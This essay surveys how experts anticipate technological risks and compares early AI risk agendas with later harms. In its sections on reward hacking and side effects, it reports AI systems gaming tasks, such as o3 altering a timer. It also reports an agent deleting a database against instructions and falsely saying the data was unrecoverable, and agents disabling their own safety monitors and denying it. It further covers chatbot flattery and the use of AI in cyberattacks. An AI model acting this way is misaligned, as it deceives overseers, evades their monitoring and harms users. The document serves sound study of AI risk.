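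In another experiment, 66 people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99 per cent of the time, but they were right only 73 per cent of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were wrong one time in ten. A second group did only somewhat better after a 20-minute lecture on probability. In related studies, most participants were willing to bet on their odds, and they lost enough that the researchers gave the money back.

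Experts can make the same mistake when they have to go beyond their data. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range that should have had an even chance of containing the actual height. None of the ranges did. If the chances had been even and the engineers' errors independent, all seven would have missed only 1 time in 128. However, they were all judging the same embankment, so one shared wrong assumption could have misled them all, much as one wave disabled 12 generators at Fukushima. WASH-1400 used the same kind of procedure to set its error ranges, which its reviewers found too narrow.

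Some experts judge their uncertainty well. When American weather forecasters give a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on roughly 70 per cent of those days. But they find out the next day whether they were right, while people who assess a new technology may wait decades.

Slovic and colleagues also list six common ways in which experts overlook or misjudge a path to disaster:

- They ignore human error, such as the misread instruments at Three Mile Island.
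- They trust current science too much. The insecticide DDT came into wide use before scientists had considered its side effects.
- They study the parts of a system but not how the parts work together. Designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.
- They are slow to detect gradual damage. People had long counted mining accidents as a cost of coal before anyone noticed what acid rain did to lakes and forests.
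- They forget that people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage building on flood plains, so the average yearly damage can rise.
- They miss common-cause failures, such as the Browns Ferry fire, which damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

This list fits the nuclear power and asbestos cases fairly well, but none of its six items covers people who use a technology to do harm on purpose, as with the weapons that the Asilomar organisers excluded or the incitement in Myanmar. The examples are also all known failures, so they can't show how often experts make each mistake.

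### Hindsight bias and the reading of case histories

In 1975 Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar historical events, including a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told one group nothing about the outcome and told each of the other groups that a different one of four possible outcomes had occurred. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

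Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57 per cent. The probability given to a Gurkha victory rose from 21 to 38 per cent among students who believed that was the result. All the groups had read the same account of the war, so the account cannot explain these increases. In later experiments, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the result, but they still could not ignore it.

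People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were. Afterwards, if students thought an event had occurred, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

Anyone who reads about Fukushima already knows that the wave came, so the earlier tsunami warnings are likely to seem clearer than they did to the plant's owner. The foresight test offers partial protection, because hindsight cannot create a warning that nobody printed, but it can still make a real one seem more persuasive than it was. Hindsight can also make sensible caution look foolish, as with the American officials who prepared for a swine flu epidemic in 1976 without knowing that it would never arrive.

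Explaining how events could have turned out differently can reduce hindsight bias, but in 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found that the bias grew when they asked people for ten alternative explanations instead of two. People struggled to think of ten, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable. Similarly, assessors who have to list many possible harms might conclude that there are few left to find if they run out of ideas quickly.

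### Imagining that a plan has failed

The premortem, a popular method that the psychologist Gary Klein promoted in 2007, tries to make use of hindsight. A group makes a plan or judgement and then imagines that it has turned out badly. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) explains that each member writes down possible reasons alone before the group shares them. Working alone first should help people raise doubts that a confident colleague might discourage.

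*A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats a widely quoted claim that this kind of exercise can improve people's ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30 per cent. The claim goes further than the research behind it. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain imagined events and found that people gave fuller explanations when they treated the event as certain. The researchers could count and classify the reasons but could not check them against a real outcome.

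There is better evidence that premortems reduce overconfidence. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people evaluated a plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. This loss of confidence could be valuable even if the group found no new danger, provided the doubt was justified.

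### Tools for designers of AI products

Since 2024 several research groups have tested tools that help people anticipate the harms of an AI product. *Farsight* (2024) describes one of the more informative tests, of a tool that shows designers reports of past incidents along with AI-generated suggestions of possible uses, affected people and harms. The tool also has a simpler version, Farsight Lite.

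The 42 participants first listed the harms that an email summariser might cause, without help. They then used Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide to think about a program that detects toxic text. Finally they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. On average, those who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms than at the start, those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more, and those who had used the written guide named 0.14 fewer. This suggests that people learned something from the tools, since they no longer had the AI's suggestions.

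Seven raters judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe, on average, than the ones people had listed before, but they agreed so little that they could have missed a real difference. The change in how participants searched may matter more. At first most of them started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards more of them started from the people who might use the product, and those who had used the full version of Farsight were especially likely to consider people affected indirectly. This change is useful because asbestos researchers and sewer builders had missed harm to people outside their immediate view.

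Many developers, though, do not think the exercise applies to them. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to reach such developers by having an AI system write surprising, concrete stories about their own projects. In one story, maintenance software learns that few people use a building's accessible lift and delays its repairs, until the lift traps the one employee who depends on it.

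In the study, 29 practitioners looked for fairness harms in their own work, first without stories and then with either two surprising stories or two plainer ones. Those given the surprising stories found an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 for those given the plainer ones. Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice could explain some of the improvement on the second task, but it can't explain the difference between the two groups. Time may explain part of that difference, because people with the surprising stories spent 16.6 minutes on the second task, twice as long as the others.

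Other results are harder to interpret:

- Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Privy*, asked 24 practitioners without privacy expertise to assess an AI product with either a written template or an AI-assisted version. Thirteen privacy experts judged the risks from the AI-assisted version more relevant and more severe. Nobody worked without a tool, so the study can't show how much either version added.
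- Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, matched new products with records of 2,034 past AI incidents. All 11 ratings that 21 users gave their own risk plans improved after they used it, but there was no comparison group, and people may think better of any plan they have just revised.
- *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) reports high ratings from 30 designers who watched videos about a set of prompt cards. The ratings show that the designers liked the cards, which is different from finding more harms with them.

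Past incidents are worth studying because developers repeat mistakes. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, point out that Google software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015 and that Meta's labelled Black men as primates six years later. Students in their class had a better sense of how common and serious AI harms were after exploring a database of such cases.

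A tool built from past cases also misses whatever its makers left out. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, drew on 774 examples of AI products and failures to help teams spot products that are unlikely to work well enough to be safe. They deliberately excluded misuse such as deepfake pornography, and say so openly. The exclusion is reasonable for their purpose, but a team that used only this method would have the same gap as the 1980 list of experts' mistakes.

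### Without a complete list

A car's faults are more or less known, so the psychologists could remove some from the tree and calculate what share people should have given to "all other problems". Nobody has the full tree for a new technology. Even for the car, the "correct" share of 46.8 per cent came from other students' estimates, not from records of real breakdowns. The full tree may also have left out causes, and if so, those students probably gave too little to "all other problems" too.

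The studies of AI tools have a similar weakness. They count the harms people name, but a longer list is not necessarily better, and most of the products were hypothetical or too new to have a track record. Tang and colleagues tested their system on products from a later period than it had learned from. But they had an AI model judge which past incidents looked most relevant to each product, and did not check whether a similar failure had followed.

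Researchers could instead describe an old technology as it looked when it was new, ask people to list its dangers, and compare the lists with what happened. Hindsight makes this difficult. Most adults know how social media turned out, for example, and AI models may have been trained on news about it. The test would need obscure technologies or lists that people made years ago.

Researchers can also look for harms as they emerge instead of trying to list them all in advance. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a system that sorts social media posts about AI and detects sudden increases in complaints. It found surges in posts about the privacy and security of AI agents, and about grief over AI companions, after particular product releases and service changes. This can be faster than waiting for experts to revise their categories, which may take months or years. But it can only find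 harms that people have noticed and written about, and an illness like asbestosis may take decades to appear.

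## Early AI risk agendas compared with later harms

Between 2016 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, AI researchers published several lists of the dangers they expected. These lists can't be revised in hindsight, so they can be compared with what happened in the years that followed, which was not possible in the experiments on fault trees and design tools. Four were especially prominent: a 2016 paper on accidents, a 2018 report on malicious use, OpenAI's 2019 documents about its program GPT-2, and a 2021 survey from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The last two concern language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in a text.

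Later AI harms are recorded less completely than reactor accidents. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It held over 400 in 2023, when Feffer and colleagues used it in their class, and over 1,000 two years later, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Part of that growth comes from wider use of AI and more reporting. Journalists notice a car crash more easily than a teenager who has gradually stopped seeing friends. Company disclosures, lawsuits and police reports fill some of the gaps, but companies choose much of what they disclose, and many lawsuits end before a court decides the facts.

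### What each document covered

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, studied accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour by poorly designed machine-learning systems. They explained five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish the job.
- It closes its eyes because its designers reward it for seeing no mess.
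- It throws away something valuable because nobody has time to check every decision.
- It experiments with mopping by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It takes habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

They left privacy, discrimination and deliberate misuse to other researchers.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Its 26 authors drew on a workshop in Oxford and considered attacks on computers, physical attacks and threats to political debate. They left out accidents and wider effects such as mass unemployment.

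A year later, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 and listed four feared misuses: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). The company delayed the largest version, releasing four versions of increasing size over nine months. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained what OpenAI had learned from the delay.

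In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks in six areas, from discrimination to environmental damage, and marked risks as already observed or only anticipated. They excluded systems that handle images as well as text, and abilities that seemed several years away. They also expected to miss risks that would become visible only with time.

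These lists share contributors. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote the 2016 paper, the 2018 report and the GPT-2 announcement. Miles Brundage and Jack Clark worked on the 2018 report and the GPT-2 release. If all three lists omit a harm, that could therefore reflect the interests of one small group.

| Later harm | Result by late 2026 | Closest early document |
|---|---|---|
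| AI systems exploit flaws in their goals | Anticipated | 2016 |
| Criminals and spies use AI for hacking and impersonation | Anticipated, but hacking took longer than expected | 2018 |
| People rely on false answers | Anticipated | 2021 |
| Chatbots flatter their users | Cause anticipated, harm to users underweighted | 2016 |
| People become emotionally dependent on chatbots | Named but underweighted | 2021 |
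| People make sexual images of others without consent | Absent as a harm to the people shown | 2018 |
| Propagandists flood the internet with AI-written news | Feared but smaller than expected so far | 2019 |
| Terrorists attack with autonomous robots | Feared but smaller than expected so far | 2018 |

### Systems that exploit flaws in their goals

In reinforcement learning, designers give a system a numerical reward, and the system learns to repeat whatever earns it. The reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, so a robot that earns points for using cleaning fluid may pour it down the drain. Amodei and colleagues called this reward hacking and expected it to become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex. They argued that it had general causes beyond careless design.

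"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016, correctly identified reward hacking as a risk, meaning that an AI system might score well without doing the task its designers intended. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets for points, without ever finishing the race. In June 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported far more sophisticated cheating by OpenAI's model o3. When METR asked o3 to make a program run faster, in some attempts it altered the timer instead. On one set of research tasks, METR found reward hacking in about 30 per cent of attempts.

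"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated harmful side effects with a hypothetical cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. In July 2025 a real AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, deleted a company's live database while the businessman Jason Lemkin was testing the programming service Replit. Lemkin had told it to make no changes. The agent then said, wrongly, that he could not recover the data.

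More serious cases followed in 2026. In September, OpenAI published six incidents under a new disclosure framework. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Two further cases came in October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes how one agent, which had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports the denial.

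The agent that silenced the alerts looks much like the robot in the vase example, since it may have followed one instruction at the expense of something nobody had told it to protect. But OpenAI could not satisfactorily explain the behaviour or say whether the agents were overzealous or tended to evade monitoring. The cases therefore support the general prediction of unintended behaviour better than they support any single mechanism described in 2016.

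The 2016 paper also partly anticipated the concealment. Amodei and colleagues suggested planting deliberate weaknesses as "trip wires" to catch a misbehaving system, but warned that a capable system might recognize them and keep misbehaving in less obvious ways.

### Hacking and impersonation

Attackers once had to choose between sending many crude messages and researching a few victims carefully. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken that trade-off, because software could tailor a message to each victim with little effort. They also predicted automated searches for software flaws and automated negotiations with victims of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. At the time they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but 62 per cent of respondents to a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, expected one within 12 months.

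Clear public evidence of large AI-run attacks took about seven years to appear. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although it sometimes invented results and only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

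A year later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks that used AI. It found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. This fits the 2018 report's prediction that AI would expand existing threats, though the largest effects came after that report's five-year horizon.

Brundage and colleagues were specific about impersonation in their 2018 report. They thought chatbots might "eventually masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In early 2024, Hong Kong police said a finance worker had paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the company's supposed chief financial officer, were fake.

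### Harm from systems that only give answers

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only make recommendations to people "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". They worried more about systems that act directly on the world, such as machines running a factory. They also expected a badly designed advertising system to lose revenue only temporarily, until its owners fixed it. Both judgements were reasonable for most software at the time, but the paper gave little weight to what a convincing answer can lead a person to do.

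Weidinger and colleagues took this danger more seriously. A language model learns which words are likely to follow others, and a likely sentence may still be false. They argued that a model right 99 per cent of the time could be more dangerous than one right half the time, because people would come to rely on the more accurate one. Their examples were bad medical and legal advice.

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings. Incorrect answers were already common when the DeepMind researchers wrote, so their forecast that trained professionals would trust such answers was more impressive than their forecast of the errors.

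Flattery is harder to classify as foreseen or overlooked, because one of the four documents explained its cause without describing the harm. Amodei and colleagues noted that designers could not have a person spend hours inspecting every result, so they would use quicker signals such as "does the user seem happy". A system might then learn to please people instead of helping them, but the harm in their example was a dirty office.

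Chatbot companies faced the same problem when they began training models on users' ratings. In this invented example, a company scores each answer by adding its usefulness to the weighted chance that it gets a thumbs-up.

| Reply to a bad business plan | Usefulness out of 10 | Chance of a thumbs-up | Score with a weight of 5 | Score with a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 8 | 40% | 10.0 | 12.0 |
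| Praise | 5 | 85% | 9.25 | 13.5 |

Doubling the weight makes praise the better answer, although the person needs the criticism just as much.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it praised users excessively and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, a few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

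Myra Cheng, who had helped write the DeepMind survey, later led a Stanford University study of 11 AI models. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers more highly, so companies that follow ratings have a reason to keep their models flattering.

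The DeepMind survey comes closest to warning about sycophancy when it notes that false information can make people more confident in an unsupported opinion they already hold. In September 2021, three months before the survey appeared, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published an essay describing "sycophants", AI systems that learn to do whatever wins human approval. The idea was therefore already public, and it seems to have been overlooked in the survey.

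### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Weidinger and colleagues came closer to anticipating emotional dependence than any of the earlier documents. They expected language models to enable human-like "companionship agents" and warned that people might trust such systems too much. In one of their invented exchanges, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a qualified therapist. They also cited a test in which a medical chatbot told a fictitious patient to commit suicide.

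The danger they described was still much milder than what followed. The psychological harm they named was disappointment when a chatbot proved unsuitable. They mentioned addiction in a single clause, about what companies might build with the private feelings users revealed. They did not discuss attachment to a chatbot as a harm in itself.

Some of the gravest allegations appear in lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had killed himself, sued Character.AI. She said he had become deeply attached to one of the company's chatbots, and that it had presented itself as a therapist. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what had caused his death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI after his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility.

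On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend and that had encouraged his plan. In 2023, a British judge sentenced him to nine years. He was also mentally ill, so his actions cannot be blamed entirely on the chatbot.

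Such cases show how bad the harm can be but not how common it is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. The estimate depends on how the company defines attachment, and some of those people may benefit from the conversations.

A four-week study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less. The researchers assigned people at random to different kinds of conversation but did not control how long they talked, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. There is good evidence that some people become dependent on chatbots, but only weak evidence that chatbots make the average user lonelier.

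This harm was easy to foresee. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In December 2017 the IEEE, an association of engineers, published a draft guide to AI ethics with a chapter on machines that respond to emotions. The chapter covered intimate relationships with machines, as well as systems that manipulate feelings.

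More than a year later, the GPT-2 announcement listed better "dialogue agents" as a useful application of the model. Solaiman and colleagues also listed chatbots as a benefit, under entertainment. Their example of a chatbot going wrong was Tay, a Microsoft program that internet users had taught to post offensive messages. GPT-2 was too incoherent to be much of a companion, so ranking the risks of chatbot companionship low would have been defensible, but leaving them out was an oversight.

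Early lists also influence later ones. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many published lists, started from a later version of the DeepMind survey, partly because other researchers cited that work so often. The compilers then revised the categories to fit what they found elsewhere. Copying the categories unchanged might have repeated the survey's judgement of what mattered.

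### Sexual images made without consent

In December 2017 the journalist Samantha Cole reported in the online magazine *Motherboard* that someone was using AI to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Two months later, Brundage and colleagues mentioned these "deepfakes" as a sign that people would soon be unable to trust video. They described scenarios in which politicians appeared to say things they had never said, but did not list the humiliation of the women in the videos among the harms.

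"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" defined malicious use broadly enough to cover sexual deepfakes, since it included attempts to undermine the security of individuals. The report cited the videos but classified them under a different harm. In July 2018 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron released a paper on deepfakes that discussed sexual exploitation as well as the dangers to democracy and national security. They had a few more months of evidence, though the basic facts had been public since December 2017.

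By September 2019 the security company Deeptrace had counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornographic. The GPT-2 announcement in February 2019 had mentioned deepfakes only as a reason to be more sceptical about images. GPT-2 produced text, so its makers had little reason to assess pornography. The DeepMind survey also excluded image systems, but Weidinger and colleagues did so more responsibly, by stating the exclusion and referring readers to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford survey.

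Such images later became easy enough for children to make. In 2024 a Spanish youth court gave 15 minors a year's probation for spreading AI-made nude images of girls in the town of Almendralejo. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The group extrapolated from a sample, and not all the images showed real people, but even a much lower figure would far exceed what Deeptrace found in 2019.

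Deepfake pornography may be the most serious omission in the four documents, measured by the number of people harmed. Most of its victims have been women and girls, and a workshop on national security would have considered few of them. The 2018 report devoted many pages to threats against states, companies and public debate.

### Fake news and robot attacks

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 mainly because it feared that people would use the model to produce large amounts of convincing fake text. The fear had some basis. Researchers at Cornell University selected the best fake news stories from the model's two largest versions, and readers found them about as credible as real *New York Times* articles.

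Few people seem to have used GPT-2 that way. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct evidence of it. Discussion had declined by May 2019, and those involved showed little technical skill. The researchers acknowledged that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The full model became public in November 2019, and no known wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed. Withholding the model cannot explain the lack of one after its release, and the fear about this model was probably a false alarm.

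The delay still had little downside, and OpenAI's reason for it also applied to later models. The Stanford survey notes that the company hoped to allow time for testing and for society to adapt. It proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported unflattering results.

Stronger models had a limited effect on elections at first. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes across the British, French and European Union elections of 2024, and no evidence that they had changed a result. Campaigns used far more AI-made video in the American midterm elections of 2026. Conclusions based on 2024 could therefore soon be out of date, although wide use does not show that the videos changed many votes.

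The physical attacks in the 2018 report have been rarer still. In one scenario, assassins hide a bomb in a cleaning robot, which recognises a finance minister and explodes. Brundage and colleagues expected robots and drones to help attackers more than defenders in the near term. Armies now use drones that can steer themselves towards a target, but terrorists do not commonly use autonomous robots as weapons. In the best-known American case involving AI, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel, and Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that he had asked the chatbot ChatGPT about explosives.

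The lack of robot attacks may be because autonomous machines are still harder to use than a human driver or gunman, or because police and manufacturers stopped some plots early. The first explanation seems more likely, since robotics has advanced more slowly than chatbots, and simple weapons remain easy to obtain.

### Harms that depend on more capable systems

The largest harms that AI researchers have predicted, including human extinction, involve systems more capable than any that exist today. The four documents mostly did not cover these harms. Amodei and colleagues thought it more productive to discuss practical problems than extreme scenarios about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Brundage and colleagues excluded the effects of human-level AI from their main scope, although they cited a survey in which most researchers thought AI was more likely than not to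 match people at every task within 50 years. Weidinger and colleagues excluded superintelligence altogether.

No AI system had caused such a catastrophe by December 2026, but that does not refute the predictions, just as the absence of grey goo is little evidence of what a working assembler would do. The smaller incidents do not prove that a catastrophe is coming, either. An agent that disables an alert during a programming task shows that it can undermine supervision, but people noticed and could still correct it. The main dispute is whether people could do the same with a much more capable system.

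Critics reasonably object to predictions that no present event can count against, because they are hard to test. Researchers can make such predictions more useful by stating which failures they expect to see first and at what level of ability. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) did this for reward hacking by linking it to more complex systems and tasks. If models had become far more capable without exploiting flaws in their rewards, that would have been evidence against the paper's account.

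## What AI safety researchers study and what experts rank highest

The agendas of 2016 to 2021 set out what a few dozen people thought AI researchers should worry about. The field has since grown large enough for others to count what its members publish, and four studies from 2025 and 2026 did so, using different definitions of safety. Their counts can be compared with official agendas and surveys of experts.

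### What fills the papers on AI safety

Silva and Oduro (2026) examined in *Whose Safety?* whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Three of the conferences specialise in ethics and society, and seven cover general machine learning or language technology. A language model classified every paper as safety, ethics, reliability or other. A related model with longer instructions then checked the likely safety and ethics papers, removed those that raised the concern only in passing, and assigned each of the rest a main topic. This left 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

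The number of papers on safety grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). In 2025, safety overtook ethics.

| Main topic | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
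| Scheming and deception by AI systems | 14 | 0.6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the damage an untrusted system can do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological misuse | 1 | Less than 0.1% |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72 per cent of the safety papers. Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological misuse make up 1.3 per cent in total, and Silva and Oduro conclude that the field publishes very little on the catastrophes it warns about. The table exaggerates this shortage because it counts each paper only under its main topic. A paper on detecting signs of deception inside a model would probably count under interpretability, and one on getting a chatbot to explain how to make weapons would count under red-teaming. Still, few of these papers study the dangers directly.

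The evidence in the papers is also narrow. About 94 per cent rely on automated measurements, such as a model's score on a standard test. About 1 per cent include a study of people, 0.8 per cent draw on systems in real use and 0.4 per cent audit a system. Even ethics researchers study people in only about a tenth of their papers.

Some of the contrast between the two fields comes from the sorting rules. The researchers told the model to put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem, which helps explain why only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. The wording of the 254 papers in either class that focus on race is a better test, and only 3 of those describe racial harm as a safety problem. Several of the others found that filters for toxic language, which are a safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English,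 but they presented this as an ethics problem.

The totals also depend heavily on the definition of safety. Silva and Oduro compared their results with an earlier study that counted robustness and explainability as safety. Of 1,882 papers that the earlier study had labelled as safety, they classed only 27 per cent the same way.

### Harms that appear after release

A laboratory test can miss how a chatbot affects someone who talks to it every evening for a year. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for work on such effects among 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. The papers appeared between January 2020 and March 2025 and came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

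A language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words about high-risk uses and effects, including medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and copyright. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with these topics.

Strauss and colleagues put much of the blame on commercial pressure, since a company has little reason to publicise its product's faults. That can't be the whole explanation, because universities did hardly any better. Access to data may matter as much, because companies hold the records of what users ask and what goes wrong, and outsiders mostly can't see them. The count leaves out system cards, the safety reports that companies release with new models, so it misses some of the companies' work.

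In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for research on addiction to AI and on deskilling, the gradual loss of abilities that people hand over to a machine. They searched papers from the main AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 for terms such as "addictive", "over-reliance" and "deskill". Of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned safety, but only 10 concerned effects on users' minds or mental health. Over the whole period, the search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. The technical documents for seven families of AI models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, also contained little on these subjects.

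A keyword search can miss papers that use other words. For example, Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a study called *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, whose title contains none of their search terms for deskilling. But researchers would have to find hundreds more papers with a better list of terms to show that these harms are a common subject.

Researchers outside the AI conferences have studied them. A 2025 study in a medical journal looked at doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, they found precancerous growths 28 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. Other changes over those months may explain part of the drop. In a trial with almost 1,000 business consultants, those with an AI assistant did better at data-science tasks but worse on technical questions about the skills involved.

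The evidence on addiction is weaker, because most studies are surveys that ask people about their habits and feelings at a single moment.

### The vocabularies of safety and ethics

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. The ethics papers were the complete proceedings of two conferences from 2018 onwards. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, so the safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

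For each word, they calculated how much more often it appeared in one group than in the other. Words about injustice, racial disparity, facial recognition and recourse (a person's chance to challenge a decision) appeared almost only in ethics papers. Words about catastrophic risks, software bugs and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) appeared almost only in safety papers.

But researchers in the two fields often work on the same problems under different names. Both groups try to explain how models reach their answers, design tests that measure what they are meant to, prevent misuse, and teach systems human values.

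A language model then scored how far each paper discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined ideas from both. By this measure, 95.4 per cent of papers did little of either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe such disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the disagreements, but a low score is not evidence of intent, because someone writing about a narrow technical problem often has no reason to discuss a neighbouring field. About 40 per cent of the safety papers referred to ethics, though usually only in passing.

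The choice of papers may also make the divide look wider than it is. Silva and Oduro found that about two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics sample includes no papers from those conferences.

### What the official agendas add

Official agendas include several harms that few of the counted papers address. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) followed a meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including company staff, academics and government officials. It covers technical research on general-purpose AI, but not policy research or narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

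The document divides research into four parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and helping society withstand failures. The last part got its own heading in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

They also list priorities for seven policy areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health, AI agents in the economy, models that anyone can download, and loss of control. For mental health, they recommend releasing new models gradually and measuring the effects on users, as in a clinical trial. They also want developers to test for flattery and look out for vulnerable users. For biological weapons, the priorities include experiments on how much a model would help an attacker and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The list also explicitly includes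 sexual images made without consent, which the early agendas left out.

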